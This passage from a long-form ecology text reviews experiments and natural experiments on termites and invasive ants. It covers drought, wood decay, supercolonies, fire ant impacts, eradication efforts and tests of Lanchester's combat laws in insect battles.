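The same research group also removed termites. For *Termites mitigate the effects of drought in tropical rainforest* (2019), Ashton, Griffiths and colleagues dug out mounds and laid poisoned cellulose, which termites eat and most other animals do not. There were four treated plots and four controls, according to HKU Bulletin's *Termites’ Role in Sorting out Droughts*. The treatment cut termite feeding by 45%, mostly among large species that eat wood. The team compared the plots during the severe El Niño drought of 2015–16 and again after the rains returned.

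Termites were more than twice as abundant in the untreated plots during the drought as they were afterwards. During the drought, leaf litter in those plots decomposed 41% faster than in the treated plots and was 22% shallower. The top five centimetres of soil held 36% more moisture, and planted seedlings of a woody climber were 51% more likely to survive. Seven soil nutrients, including nitrate and potassium, were more unevenly spread, though the average amounts were the same. None of these differences remained after the drought.

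Some of these results are better supported than others. The team judged most of them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that improves as a statistical model fits the data better and worsens with every extra term. If adding termite suppression improved the score by less than 2, the team counted it as no effect. The improvement was 7 for litter depth and 6 for litter decomposition, but only 3 for soil moisture and for seedlings. An improvement of Δ means that the data support the better model e^(Δ/2) times as strongly, or about 33, 20 and 4.5 times for these results. The effect on litter is therefore well supported, while the benefit to seedlings, the most repeated finding, is suggestive. The difference in moisture was also small in absolute terms, because the soil held only about 2% water in the drought. An increase of 36% amounts to little over half a percentage point, though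 that may matter to a seedling with shallow roots.

Ashton and colleagues point out that the forest may still have been recovering when they took the later measurements, and that they had only one drought to study. However, about half of the termite feeding continued in the treated plots, so the full effect of termites is probably larger than the measured one. No other animals replaced the termites, which accounted for all the leaf decomposition that the team could attribute to larger invertebrates. A 2015 model of dry grassland by the ecologist Juan Bonachela and colleagues had already suggested that termite mounds help plants there survive with less rain, but Ashton and colleagues tested the idea experimentally in a rain forest.

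### Wood at 133 sites

Both experiments come from one island. In *Termite sensitivity to temperature affects global wood decay rates*, Zanne, Flores-Moreno and colleagues (2022) ran the same wood decay test at 133 sites on six continents. At each site, researchers laid out pairs of pine blocks wrapped in fine mesh. Microbes could reach both blocks, but only one had larger holes in its mesh to let termites in. The researchers collected 8,922 blocks over periods of up to four years.

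Termites found more than half of the wood blocks per year only where the average annual temperature exceeded about 21 °C. In hot places, they found more blocks at dry sites than at wet ones. At 25 °C, the estimated rate of discovery was 1.9 times as high with 250 millimetres of rain a year as with 2,700. In cool places the pattern reversed, and termites found almost nothing at dry sites.

Once termites had found a block, its decay depended steeply on temperature. Ecologists express this with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which a rate rises for every 10 °C:

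k(T + ΔT) = k(T) · Q₁₀^(ΔT/10)

Here k is the rate of decay per year and T the temperature. For wood termites had not found, Q₁₀ was 1.73 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 2.09), which is normal for decay by microbes. For wood they had found, it was 6.85 (4.73 to 9.92). A site 5 °C warmer than another would therefore lose undiscovered wood about 1.3 times as fast and discovered wood about 2.6 times as fast.

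The 6.85-fold increase per 10 °C combines how fast each termite works with differences between sites, since warm sites have different termite species and probably more termites. A given colony would not necessarily eat 6.85 times as much if it warmed by 10 °C. The figure also comes from comparing blocks that termites had chosen with blocks that they had not. The researchers assigned the mesh, but the termites may have preferred blocks or spots where wood would have decayed quickly anyway. The pine was foreign to every site, which made the sites comparable but may have made the wood more or less attractive than local timber. Zanne and colleagues expect termites to spread as the climate warms. They estimate that termites could already find more than half of the dead wood each year across 30% of the world's land.

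### Soil and carbon worldwide

A 2025 synthesis in *Nature* by Wu, Du and colleagues pooled studies of soil worked by termites, ants and earthworms. The team reviewed more than 1,000 articles from six continents, according to iDiv, the German research centre that supported the project. All three groups increased plant growth, the mass of soil microbes and soil respiration (the carbon dioxide that soil gives off). Termite mounds increased plant growth most where phosphorus was scarce, mainly in the tropics, and ant nests did so where nitrogen was scarce, mainly in temperate regions. *Soil invertebrate body size groups and effect magnitude*, a separate synthesis of 90 publications, found that soil respiration was about 60% higher in the presence of either ants or termites.

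Most such studies compare the rich patch at a nest or mound with the ground nearby, so a 60% effect there does not mean a 60% effect across the landscape. The insects may also have built on soil that was already good. Earthworms enrich soil in the same ways without colonies, castes or division of labour, so moving a lot of soil evidently does not require a society.

Farooq and colleagues modeled what termites eat and where the carbon goes, and estimate in a preprint that termites process 1,569 ± 800 megatonnes of carbon a year. About 865 megatonnes leave as carbon dioxide, about 8 as methane, and about 690 go into the soil. Termites process about 3% of all the dead plant matter that falls each year, but 12% of the coarse wood. Their share is higher in African savannas and grasslands, where dryness slows microbes.

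The error of 800 is about half of the estimate, and most of it comes from uncertainty about how much a termite eats in a day. Published values range seventeenfold, from 0.03 to 0.5 grams of carbon per day for each gram of carbon in the termite. The total mass of termites seems more certain. Farooq and colleagues use a formula like Ito's, which relates termite mass to plant growth, but they treat the result as live weight and count 15% of it as carbon. Multiplying their densities by the area of each vegetation type gives about 49 megatonnes of carbon, close to the 50 that Rosenberg and colleagues estimated from samples.

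The model's methane estimate of 10.5 megatonnes a year is close to the 10.2 megatonnes in the Global Methane Budget, and Kristensen called the agreement "impressively consistent". But Farooq and colleagues adjusted several of the model's settings, including the share of food that becomes methane, to stay consistent with large-scale carbon flows, so the match is weaker confirmation than it looks. They also cite a 2021 experiment on dead wood that fits the model less well. It attributed about 3,200 megatonnes of carbon a year to insects of all kinds, mostly termites in the tropics, whereas the model has termites eating about 970 megatonnes of coarse wood. Microbes would release much of the carbon dioxide that termites release anyway, though more slowly, so that part is not an extra source.

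The other referee, Omar Flores, thought including termites was well justified but questioned the model's level of detail. It treats wood eaters, fungus growers and soil feeders separately, while global models normally leave out ants, earthworms and roundworms. He suggested merging the three termite groups or pooling termites with other soil animals. Whether pooling would work depends on how closely the other animals' effects resemble those of termites, and comparing their masses would not show this.

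### What removal adds to counting

Nobody could have predicted from the number and mass of ants alone that they remove half of the food on a Bornean forest floor, or that other animals would leave so much of it behind when ants became scarce. A survey records which animals are present, but an experiment that removes one group and compares the result with untreated plots nearby also measures how much the other animals make up for the loss. In Borneo they made up for little of it. Such an experiment can also find that a group has no effect even though it is present, as Ashton and colleagues found for termites once the rains returned.

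Poisoning a colony cannot show how much of its effect comes from its organization rather than its other advantages, however, because the poison removes the ants and their appetite along with their trails and castes. To show that ants matter because of their coordination, a researcher would need to keep the same mass of ants on the plot and remove only the coordination, which is hard to do in a forest. This is even harder with termites, because removing them also removes the gut microbes and fungi that make wood edible.

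## Invasions: what happens when ants reach new ground

When a ship or a load of soil carries an ant species to a new place, ecologists can compare land the ants have overrun with similar land they have not reached. Holway and colleagues (2002) list six species among the most widespread, abundant and damaging invaders. Four of these, the yellow crazy ant, the red imported fire ant, the African big-headed ant and the Argentine ant, have well-documented histories. These invasions are natural experiments in which nobody assigned the ants to places at random, so a good study has to rule out the possibility that the places they overran already differed from the others.

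### Crazy ants and red crabs

Christmas Island, an Australian territory of 134 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean, is mostly rain forest. The main animal on the forest floor is the red land crab, which reaches densities of up to 1.8 per square metre and eats so many seedlings and fallen leaves that the ground stays fairly open. Yellow crazy ants (*Anoplolepis gracilipes*) reached the island in the early twentieth century and stayed rare for decades. Biologists first detected a supercolony in 1989. By 2001 supercolonies with thousands of ants per square metre covered about 25 square kilometres, a quarter of the forest.

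*Invasional "meltdown" on an oceanic island* (O'Dowd, Green and Lake, 2003) compared six one-hectare sites that crazy ants had overrun one or two years earlier with six similar sites that had few or none. The two sites in each pair were within 200 metres of each other. Forest-floor counts are averages per 80 square metres.

| Measure | Invaded | Uninvaded |
|---|---|---|
| Crab burrows | 2.3 | 95.7 |
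| Dead crabs | 51.8 | 0 |
| Seedlings | 1,376 | 45 |
| Seedling species | 22.2 | 6.3 |
| Ground under leaf litter | 87% | 43% |
| Scale insects per 20 cm of stem | 115 | 8 |
| Canopy trees with dieback | 51% | 18% |

The ants kill a crab by swarming over it and spraying formic acid into its eyes and mouthparts, and it usually dies within two days. They eat the body and nest in the burrow. Crabs from uninvaded forest also die when their yearly migration to the sea crosses a supercolony. The team estimated that 10 to 15 million crabs had died, a quarter to a third of the island's population. With the crabs gone, seedlings and dead leaves piled up. O'Loughlin (2016) reports that non-native land snails, which can enter intact forest, are also much denser where the ants have removed the crabs.

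In the canopy, the ants tend scale insects, which suck sap and excrete a sugary liquid called honeydew. Scale insects were more than ten times as dense in invaded forest, and sooty mould grew on the surplus honeydew. The Tahitian chestnut (*Inocarpus fagifer*), one of the dominant trees, suffered most. At one invaded site it made up 28% of the living canopy trees and 83% of the dead ones.

The evidence that the ants caused the changes on the forest floor is strong. The invaded and uninvaded sites had the same mix of canopy trees, and earlier experiments that kept crabs out of 25-square-metre plots had produced the same surge of seedlings and litter. The order of events in the canopy is less clear. The ants had been on the island for about 70 years without doing visible harm, so their social organization alone cannot explain the outbreak. A likely explanation is that the scale insects, at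 least one of which people had introduced, became numerous enough to feed supercolonies.

Control efforts on the island support this. In 2002, helicopters spread poisoned bait over the supercolonies and killed nearly all the ants in the treated areas, but new supercolonies formed within a few years. In a later field experiment, Peter Green's group cut ants off from the honeydew in the canopy, and their activity on the ground fell by about 95% within four weeks. Parks Australia then tried to reduce the ants' honeydew supply. In December 2016 it began releasing a Malaysian wasp that lays its eggs in the most important of the scale insects, and the wasp established itself and spread. Because the wasp harms the ants only indirectly, its effect is slower and harder to measure than that of poison.

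### Fire ants in Texas, and twelve years later

The red imported fire ant (*Solenopsis invicta*) comes from South America and reached Mobile, Alabama, in the 1930s. Around 1980 it appeared at the Brackenridge Field Laboratory, a 32-hectare reserve in Austin, Texas, and spread across it at 18 to 35 metres a year. Sanford Porter and Dolores Savignano sampled the reserve in 1987, when part of it was still uninfested. With equal sampling effort, they found 32 ant species in the uninfested part and 16, including the fire ant, in the infested part. In the infested part, fire ants occupied about 94% of the baits and made up more than 99% of the ants in pitfall traps. Their 1990 paper became a standard example of the effects an invasive ant can have.

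Morrison (2002), in *Long-term impacts of an arthropod-community invasion by the imported fire ant*, resurveyed the reserve in 1999, after fire ants had spread through all of it. He used the original maps to put traps and baits as close as possible to their 1987 positions. The number of ant species, their diversity and the abundance of native ants had all returned to the levels found at uninfested sites in 1987. Fire ants were still the most common species, but they occupied only about 40% of the baits and made up almost a third of the ants in the traps. At the sites that had been infested in 1987, the May catch of fire ants fell from 4,577 to 499.

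The resurvey also strengthens the original study, because the formerly infested and uninfested sites no longer differed in 1999. This suggests that the fire ants, rather than a lasting difference in habitat, had caused the earlier contrast. Some native species did decline. The tropical fire ant (*Solenopsis geminata*), a close relative of the invader, survived in one small area with about a dozen colonies.

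Morrison sampled in a single year, and his traps lacked the plastic liners used in 1987. His traps caught far more of almost everything, including about ten times as many beetles per uninfested site, so the native ants may have recovered less than his counts suggest. The change in traps is less likely to explain the fall in the fire ants' share, because a trap that catches more of everything should catch more fire ants too.

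In both years the reserve had the same form of fire ant, with many queens per colony and no territorial borders between nests. Yet this kind of colony was about nine times as abundant at the infested sites in 1987 as in 1999. Morrison suggests that the ants declined because they had used up much of their food or because natural enemies had begun to reduce their numbers. A parasite that limits fire ant colonies in South America had reached the reserve by 2000.

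### Big-headed ants, elephants and lions

The whistling-thorn tree covers large areas of the savanna in Laikipia, Kenya. Native acacia ants of the genus *Crematogaster* live in its hollow thorns and swarm over any elephant that tries to eat it. According to the Natural History Museum, the invasive African big-headed ant (*Pheidole megacephala*) kills the adult acacia ants, eats their eggs and young, and does nothing to protect the tree. Earlier research found that elephants then eat or break five to seven times as many trees.

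*Disruption of an ant-plant mutualism shapes interactions between lions and their primary prey* (Kamaru, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) traces the effects of an ant invasion to the lions of the Ol Pejeta Conservancy. Lions ambush zebras from cover, so the team measured how far an animal could see in plots with and without big-headed ants. They fenced some of the plots to keep out large plant-eaters. This separated the effect of the ants from that of the elephants, which clear the trees. Popular Science's *Invasive ants leave lions scrambling for prey on the savannah* reports that visibility was 2.67 times higher in the unfenced plots that the ants had invaded. The team also tracked six prides with collars and, as Science News' *How an invasive ant changed a lion's dinner menu* describes, used a range finder to measure how open the ground was around fresh kills.

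Zebra kills were significantly less likely in the open, invaded areas. Lion numbers did not fall, probably because the lions turned to African buffalo, which rose from 0% to 42% of their kills over the study period. Buffalo are more likely than zebra to injure a lion, so the change may harm lions in ways that have not yet reduced their numbers.

Experiments support the links from ants to tree cover and from tree cover to visibility. The evidence linking visibility to kills by lions comes from tracking lions across a landscape where much else varies, and other changes could have influenced the shift to buffalo over time. Even so, the case shows that an ant can greatly affect animals it never touches. The effect depended on elephants, which were strong enough to clear the trees once the native ants were gone.

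### Argentine ants and the loss of borders

Argentine ants (*Linepithema humile*) are two to three millimetres long and have neither a sting nor a soldier caste. They have displaced most native ants that live above ground in the places they invade, including much of coastal California. In 1999 David Holway compared them with seven native species beside streams in northern California. Native species that found food quickly tended to defend it poorly, and vice versa, but Argentine ants did both well. Single Argentine workers had mixed success in fights with single native workers, but their colonies regularly drove native colonies off baits because their numbers made up for the weakness of individual workers. Mathematical models of battle can describe this effect.

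They can bring such numbers partly because neighbouring nests do not fight. Ants recognize nestmates by a mixture of waxy chemicals on the body, and in most species workers attack an ant of their own species that smells of another colony. To find the borders of a colony, researchers put workers from two nests together in a dish and record whether they fight. In 2002 Tatiana Giraud, Jes Pedersen and Laurent Keller did this with Argentine ants from southern Europe and found that all the nests belonged to one of two groups. Workers from different groups always fought, while workers from the same group never did, even when their nests were thousands of kilometres apart. The larger group extended over 6,000 kilometres of coast from Italy to the Atlantic side of Spain. In later tests, workers from this supercolony also accepted ants from the main supercolonies of California and Japan.

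Big-headed ants are similar. *Genetic Structure, Nestmate Recognition and Behaviour of Two Cryptic Species of the Invasive Big-Headed Ant* cites Australian findings that workers from nests up to 3,000 kilometres apart are not aggressive to one another and that the nests show no genetic differentiation.

Biologists have disagreed about how the Argentine ants lost the borders between their colonies. Neil Tsutsui and colleagues argued in 2000 that the loss was an accident of introduction. The Californian population descends from few founders and has about half as many variants of the genes they examined as the population in Argentina. Nests that inherit fewer differences in smell have less reason to fight. Giraud and colleagues found that the European ants had lost much less genetic diversity, and that nests of one supercolony could differ considerably in their genes without fighting. They suggested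 that natural selection had removed the rarer variants of the recognition genes after the ants arrived, because nests that carried them were attacked more often.

A 2006 study by Pedersen and colleagues weakened both accounts by finding supercolonies in Argentina too, each stretching at most a few hundred metres. On this view, the species brought its organization with it, and on new continents a single supercolony could grow without meeting a rival. The study also found that workers sharing a nest in Argentina were no more related than workers taken at random from the population, which is a puzzle for theories that explain sterile workers by kinship.

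The organization itself does seem to help. In 1998, Holway, Andrew Suarez and Ted Case paired laboratory colonies of Argentine ants, some from nests that fought each other and some from nests that did not. The peaceful pairs foraged more, raised more brood and lost fewer workers. This is among the most direct evidence that a feature of social organization contributes to an invasion, because the experiment compared colonies of the same species on the same food. However, it measures the benefit of not fighting one's own species, and a species whose colonies were too far apart to meet would get the same benefit.

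A supercolony is also less unified than its size suggests. It has so many nests that ants in distant ones could never cooperate directly. A worker from Portugal and one from Italy would share food if somebody put them together, but in practice cooperation takes place among neighbouring nests. Queens and workers walk only short distances to found new nests.

Ants that live peacefully within a supercolony evidently still fight members of their species from other supercolonies, and where two supercolonies meet, the fighting is continuous. Melissa Thomas and colleagues followed the border between two of them near San Diego and estimated in 2006 that about 15 million workers had died in six months along a front of a few kilometres. The border moved back and forth, and neither side eliminated the other.

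Fewer than 1% of ant species form supercolonies, and several of those have not invaded anywhere. One is the wood ant *Formica yessensis*, which had a supercolony of an estimated 45,000 nests and 300 million workers on the Japanese island of Hokkaido. Some ants invade successfully without forming supercolonies. Most red fire ants, in Florida and worldwide, belong to a form whose colonies have a single queen and defend territories against one another.

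### Is it the ants or the plough?

If fire ants dominate because their colonies compete better, removing them should let other ants increase. King and Tschinkel (2006), in *Experimental evidence that the introduced fire ant, Solenopsis invicta, does not competitively suppress ...*, tested this in a cattle pasture near Tallahassee, Florida. They marked out ten 40-by-40-metre plots, each with about 30 fire ant colonies, and killed colonies in five plots chosen at random, using hot water instead of poison to spare the other ants. Over two years they reduced the number of large colonies by 93% and the catch of fire ants by 60%, but other ants did not increase in number or in species. In the untreated plots, other ants were more abundant where fire ants were more abundant, which suggests that both benefited from the same conditions.

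The pasture may have been the wrong place to look for recovery, though, because six introduced species made up 89% of the other ants, leaving few native ants to benefit. Fire ant catches also fell less than colony numbers, because foragers from neighbouring colonies moved into the empty plots.

King and Tschinkel then moved to a pine forest in Florida's Apalachicola National Forest, a habitat that fire ants do not normally occupy. They mowed some plots, ploughed some and left some alone. Within each group they added fire ant colonies, soil without ants, or nothing. They repeated the nine combinations at five sites and followed them for three years. In *Fire ants and native ants, Part 2* (2008), they report that ploughing alone greatly reduced the abundance and diversity of native ants. Adding fire ants reduced some native species but not all, and ploughing and fire ants together did more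 damage than either alone.

The companion abstract, Tschinkel and King (2008), *Fire ants (Solenopsis invicta) and native ants, Part 1*, explains that the forest had been free of fire ants because the species cannot get started there by itself. Mature colonies that the researchers transplanted into undisturbed plots mostly survived, but new queens founded colonies at high rates only where the ground had been ploughed. King and Tschinkel (2016), in *Experimental Evidence That Dispersal Drives Ant Community Assembly In Human-Altered Ecosystems*, add that fire ant queens choose disturbed ground after their mating flights, and that native queens that land there seldom succeed.

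Disturbance also seems to affect how long the ants stay. *The Role of Habitat in the Persistence of Fire Ant Populations* describes a pine plantation in the same forest. Fire ants were plentiful there in 1985, soon after people had turned over the soil to plant the pines. When researchers returned in 2012, the ground cover had largely grown back and the fire ant population had declined sharply.

King and Tschinkel concluded that fire ants are "passengers" of human disturbance and not "drivers" of ecological change. Their own forest experiment supports only part of this. It shows that the ants need disturbance to arrive on their own, but that they harm native ants when people carry them in. Their later paper, *Experimental evidence for weak effects of fire ants* (2013), describes the ants' effect in that forest as roughly equal to that of ploughing, although the effect seemed to last only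 as long as the researchers kept adding colonies.

The 2013 experiment took place in a wet savanna that fire ants had invaded without any ploughing. The researchers added fire ant colonies to five plots, removed them from five and used ten as controls. Other ants did not respond, but the treatments changed fire ant numbers much less than intended. These numbers differed significantly between treatments only in the first of three years, and the removal plots never had significantly fewer fire ants than the controls. An experiment that barely alters the suspected cause can't show that the cause is weak. Stuble and colleagues (2013) raised this objection and called the claim that disturbance matters more than fire ants unsubstantiated.

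Roeder and colleagues combined fire ant removal with soil disturbance and favoured a model of "interacting drivers", in which the ants and the disturbance both contribute to the result. Their treatment also harmed other ants, so it does not settle the matter either. The Texas and Florida results are compatible if fire ants suppress native ants where native ants are still common, but have little effect in a pasture that people have already transformed because few native ants remain there.

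Fire ants don't represent all invasive ants. Crazy ants overran intact rain forest on Christmas Island. *Introduced Pheidole of the world* notes that big-headed ants usually prefer disturbed habitats but have sometimes entered forest interiors, especially on smaller islands, and displaced the ants living there.

### Transport and missing enemies

People have carried invasive ants over most of the long distances they have spread. Argentine ant queens do not fly to found colonies, and a supercolony that spreads on foot advances by about 150 metres a year at most. Suarez, Holway and Case estimated in 2001 that human cargo had spread the species across the United States about a thousand times as fast. *Life History of the Invasive Big-Headed Ant Pheidole megacephala* traces that species' spread back to at least 1793, when it was found on Mauritius. Commerce has since taken it to almost every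 warm region of the world.

An invaded country can become a source of further invasions. According to Science News, genetic evidence indicates that fire ants have spread from the southern United States to other countries in at least eight separate waves. *Discovering Native Ant Species with the Potential to Suppress Red Imported Fire Ants* reports that fire ants have reached at least 620 counties or districts in 12 provinces of mainland China, where they were first reported in 2004. The worldwide range of these species is therefore weak evidence of what colonies can achieve by themselves.

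Many introduced ants also leave their parasites and competitors behind. Fire ants are five to eight times as abundant in the United States as in South America, a figure Morrison takes from comparisons by Porter and colleagues. The species forms the same kind of colonies on both continents, so something else must explain most of the difference. Escape from enemies is the leading explanation, but the continents also differ in climate, land use and rival ants. Researchers have to introduce an enemy and observe the result to isolate its effect.

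### Collapses

Edward LeBrun and colleagues studied how a parasite affects the tawny crazy ant (*Nylanderia fulva*), a South American species. In Texas this ant reaches densities up to a hundred times those of all other ants combined and eliminates even the red fire ant. The team followed 15 local populations, some of them infected with a microsporidian, a single-celled parasite related to fungi. They reported in 2022 that every infected population had declined and that 62% had disappeared. The team also put infected ants near the nests in a state park in southern Texas. The infection spread through the whole local population within a year, and the ants were gone about two years after the release.

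The parasite shortens the lives of workers, and a colony that raises little brood in winter can't replace them before spring. The ants' organization probably helped the parasite spread, because nests that share workers and food also share infections, and no hostility between nests limits the contact. This openness between nests helps explain both how the supercolony reached such densities and why it disappeared so completely.

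Argentine ant populations have collapsed in New Zealand without any known intervention. The species was found in Auckland in 1990 and spread to many towns. Meghan Cooling, Philip Lester and colleagues revisited 150 places with recorded infestations and reported in 2012 that the ants had vanished from about 40% of them and become scarce in many others. They estimated that a population lasts about 14 years on average. Native and other introduced ants had moved back into the vacated sites. The cause of the collapse is unknown. Disease is one possibility, since a population descended from few founders may have little genetic variety to help it resist infection. Climate also mattered, as populations lasted longer in warmer and drier places.

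Yellow crazy ants likewise vanished from parts of the Seychelles they had infested, perhaps because they had run out of protein. On Bermuda, by contrast, big-headed and Argentine ants were still sharing the island after three decades, in what Morrison calls a sort of dynamic equilibrium. He warns that his own result doesn't mean the harm will fade everywhere, and fire ants remain a serious pest across much of the southern United States.

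### Eradication

Attempts to remove invasive ants have mostly succeeded when the infestation was small and the searchers found all of it. New Zealand destroyed a single fire ant nest at Auckland airport in 2001. In Australia's Kakadu National Park, Ben Hoffmann and Simon O'Connor eliminated big-headed ants from some tens of hectares with poisoned bait. In the Galápagos, park staff and scientists cleared little fire ants from about 20 hectares of Marchena Island by spreading bait by hand, and they returned for years to check. The social organization of big-headed and little fire ants makes them easier to remove in one respect, because their colonies spread on foot and an infestation therefore has an edge that people can map.

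The American campaign against red fire ants is the opposite case. From 1957 until regulators withdrew the main bait, mirex, in the late 1970s, aircraft spread insecticides over millions of hectares of the South, but the ants kept advancing. Fire ant populations often recover within one or two years of poisoning, sometimes to higher levels than before. King and Tschinkel point out that the poison also kills other ants, which leaves the kind of open ground where new fire ant queens settle. New colonies also appeared in the hot-water plots every year, so the researchers had to keep coming back.

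Australia is still trying to eradicate red fire ants, which inspectors found in Brisbane in 2001, probably several years after the ants arrived. A national eradication programme began that year. It has eliminated separate infestations, including two around the port of Gladstone, but not the main one in south-east Queensland, which by 2023 extended over several hundred thousand hectares. That year governments committed A$593 million for 2023 to 2027. The plan is to treat a band around the outside of the infested area and work inwards, while landholders and councils suppress the ants in the middle, and to clear the country by 2032. Nests have since turned up beyond the band, in northern New South Wales from late 2023 and at a coal mine in central Queensland in 2025, about 800 kilometres from the containment zone. Trucks, turf and soil can carry a colony past the band in an afternoon, so the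 programme also has to control people's movements.

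## Staged fights and Lanchester's laws: when numbers beat strength

Argentine ants regularly drive native ants off food, although a lone Argentine worker often loses to a lone native one. The number of weak fighters needed to beat a strong one depends on how they fight. In 1916 the English engineer Frederick William Lanchester published equations for this, with guns and aircraft in mind. In 1993 the biologists Nigel Franks and Lucas Partridge proposed that the same equations could describe battles between ants.

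### The two laws

Suppose R red ants and B black ants fight to the death without reinforcements. While fighting, each red ant kills opponents at rate s and each black ant at rate t. These rates represent individual strength.

In a tunnel, ants may have to fight one against one while the spare ants of the larger army wait behind. If D duels are going on at some moment, the red army is losing t·D ants a minute and the black army is losing s·D. The product s·R therefore shrinks by s·t·D a minute, and so does the product t·B. Because both shrink at the same pace, the difference between them stays fixed throughout the battle:

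s·R − t·B = constant

Under Lanchester's linear law, an army's fighting power is the strength of each ant times the number of ants. The army with more fighting power at the start still has ants left when the other has none.

On open ground every ant can join in, and several can attack one opponent. The red army now loses t·B ants a minute and the black army loses s·R. This time s·R² and t·B² shrink together, each by 2·s·t·R·B a minute, so

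s·R² − t·B² = constant

Under Lanchester's square law, an army's fighting power is the strength of each ant times the square of the number of ants. The number is squared because a larger army makes more attacks and also spreads the enemy's attacks over more ants.

If 1,000 red ants meet 500 equally strong black ants, the laws give these results:

| | Linear law (duels) | Square law (all attack at once) |
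|---|---|---|
| Red survivors | 1,000 − 500 = 500 | √(1,000² − 500²) ≈ 866 |
| Red deaths | 500 | 134 |
| Strength a black ant needs for a draw | 2 times a red ant's | 4 times a red ant's |

The square law also favours an army that fights its enemies one group at a time. Suppose the red army meets 1,000 black ants in two groups of 500, one after the other. Under the linear law the result is still a draw. Under the square law 866 red ants survive the first group and 707 survive both.

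*Lanchestrian Models of Human Combat*, a set of lecture notes, derives both laws and describes the main criticisms. The equations assume that armies never retreat, and the square law also assumes that crowding never stops attackers from reaching a target, even when they outnumber the enemy a hundred to one. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons (2003) write in *Lanchester's attrition models and fights among social animals* that data from human wars generally don't support the square law, even where attackers could concentrate.

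### Army ants, slave-makers and leafcutters

Franks and Partridge compared the habits of two kinds of ant with what each law would favour, rather than staging fights. O'Connell's newspaper account of their work, *A show of force in the colonies* (1993), describes army ant raids with up to 200,000 workers against colonies of a few thousand. The army ant *Eciton burchellii* has workers of several sizes, but almost all of those at the front are the smallest. This fits the square law, under which a colony gains more from many small fighters than from a few strong ones. Army ants also attack each nest as soon as they find it, much as the red army met its enemies in separate groups.

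Slave-making ants raid the nests of other species, where the defenders outnumber them. Many release chemicals that mimic the defenders' alarm signals. The chemicals confuse the defenders, so the raiders can fight them one at a time, which favors a small army of stronger ants. Several lineages of slave-makers evolved such chemicals independently. This fits Lanchester's theory, but confused defenders would be easier to beat whichever of his laws applied.

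Army ants concentrate their attacks. *Multi-Phase Defense by the Big-Headed Ant, Pheidole obtusospinosa, Against Raiding Army Ants* describes a raid in which groups of four to six army ants bit and stung single large defenders, most of which could do little to resist. Small workers from the defending colony helped by pulling on the legs of individual army ants.

In *Ant wars* (1996), Whitehouse and Jaffe studied which workers leafcutter colonies send to fight. Against a simulated vertebrate, colonies of *Atta laevigata* recruited mainly soldiers. After workers from two nests met, recruitment shifted from medium and large ants to mainly small ones. Whitehouse and Jaffe interpreted this as a response to the square law, since many small ants can surround a rival ant but do little to a mammal. They did not test whether a smaller number of soldiers would have done worse. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons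 add that in some other species the larger workers are especially likely to fight.

In 2000 Terrence McGlynn reported that species with small workers competed better for food in the open than in constricted spaces, as Lanchester's laws would suggest. But he measured success at getting food, which also depends on finding it. Large and small ants may differ in how well they search narrow spaces, whether or not they fight there.

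### Counting the dead

These studies looked for consequences of the square law. Until the 2000s nobody had checked whether the equations predict how many animals die. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons doubted that they would, because Lanchester had soldiers with guns in mind. A gun kills enemies but doesn't stop bullets, whereas an ant with strong jaws probably both kills more easily and is harder to kill. Ants also have to touch to fight, so the size of an ant's own army affects how often its members meet an enemy. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons therefore gave a group's fighting power a more general form:

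power = strength^λ × number^θ

The exponent on numbers, θ, is 2 under the square law and 1 under the linear law. The exponent on individual strength, λ, is 1 under both laws, but it is greater than 1 if stronger ants are also harder to kill. Ants outnumbered two to one must each be 2^(θ/λ) times as strong as their opponents to fight to a draw. With θ = 1 and λ = 2, that is only about 1.4 times, so strength would matter more than numbers.

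They also modelled crowding, in which a fourth or tenth attacker on the same victim adds less than the second. If attackers reach half their maximum killing rate when they outnumber the enemy three to one, the smaller army in the two-to-one battle needs 2.8 times the strength instead of four. They proposed estimating θ by staging fights between groups from two colonies in different ratios and finding the value that best fits the deaths.

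In 2005, Nicola Plowes and Eldridge Adams published the first such test on an animal. They staged battles between groups of red imported fire ants in different ratios and recorded the deaths, which did not fit the square law. A group's fighting ability rose roughly in proportion to its size, so doubling the number of ants about doubled it, whereas the square law predicts a fourfold increase. This direct test undercuts the idea that fire ants owe their success to a disproportionate advantage from numbers in battle.

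Termites gave a more mixed result. For *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (2022), Clifton, Lewis and colleagues staged 27 battles between colonies of *Nasutitermes corniger* from Costa Rica. They marked each colony's workers with paint and put them together in small dishes, 40 against 10, 25 against 25 or 10 against 40. If equally strong termites fought to the end, a side of 40 facing 10 would lose ten members under the linear law but only one or two under the square law. The larger side had an advantage, but a smaller one than the square law predicts.

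Video recordings of the battles did not support Lanchester's mechanism either. Under the square law, each fighter kills at a constant rate and the larger army pulls ahead as its losses fall, but an individual termite killed more effectively when nestmates were present. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons had suggested a possible explanation. If one insect holds or distracts an opponent while another bites, a pair can be more than twice as deadly as a single fighter, and the advantage exists from the first death. Clifton and colleagues tested only three pairs of colonies and left out the soldiers, whose glue works better on ants and vertebrates than on other termites.

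Batchelor, Santini and Briffa (2012), in *Size distribution and battles in wood ants*, also found that a group's strength was the sum of its members' strengths, as the linear law implies. Wood ants in smaller groups fight harder but die faster, so an ant's fighting rate is not constant either. Cerny and Blumstein (2018) tested both laws on reef fish and found some support for the linear law, but body size alone predicted dominance better.

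### Open ground and narrow lanes

Lymbery, Webber and Didham (2023), in *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare*, tested the effect of terrain directly, beginning with the video game *Age of Empires II*. A small force of strong knights could defeat up to 50 weaker swordsmen on an open field, and up to 70 where water divided the field.

They then staged battles between the Australian meat ant (*Iridomyrmex purpureus*), which is about 8 millimetres long, and the much smaller Argentine ant. A meat ant always wins one-on-one. In each battle, 20 meat ants faced between 5 and 200 Argentine ants, either in a plain plastic container or in one with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. More meat ants died as the number of Argentine ants rose, but fewer died among the strips than on the open floor.

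According to Professional Pest Manager's *Ant Battles*, all the Argentine ants died in every battle, even when they outnumbered the meat ants ten to one. Terrain affected the meat ants' losses but never which side won. Winning at those odds implies that a meat ant has at least ten times the fighting strength of an Argentine ant under the linear law, and at least a hundred times under the square law.

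The two sides also differed greatly in mass. If weight rises with the cube of length, a meat ant weighs roughly 20 to 60 times as much as an Argentine ant, so the 200 Argentine ants together weighed no more than about ten meat ants. The test does not show what would happen if two colonies sent equal masses of workers to fight.

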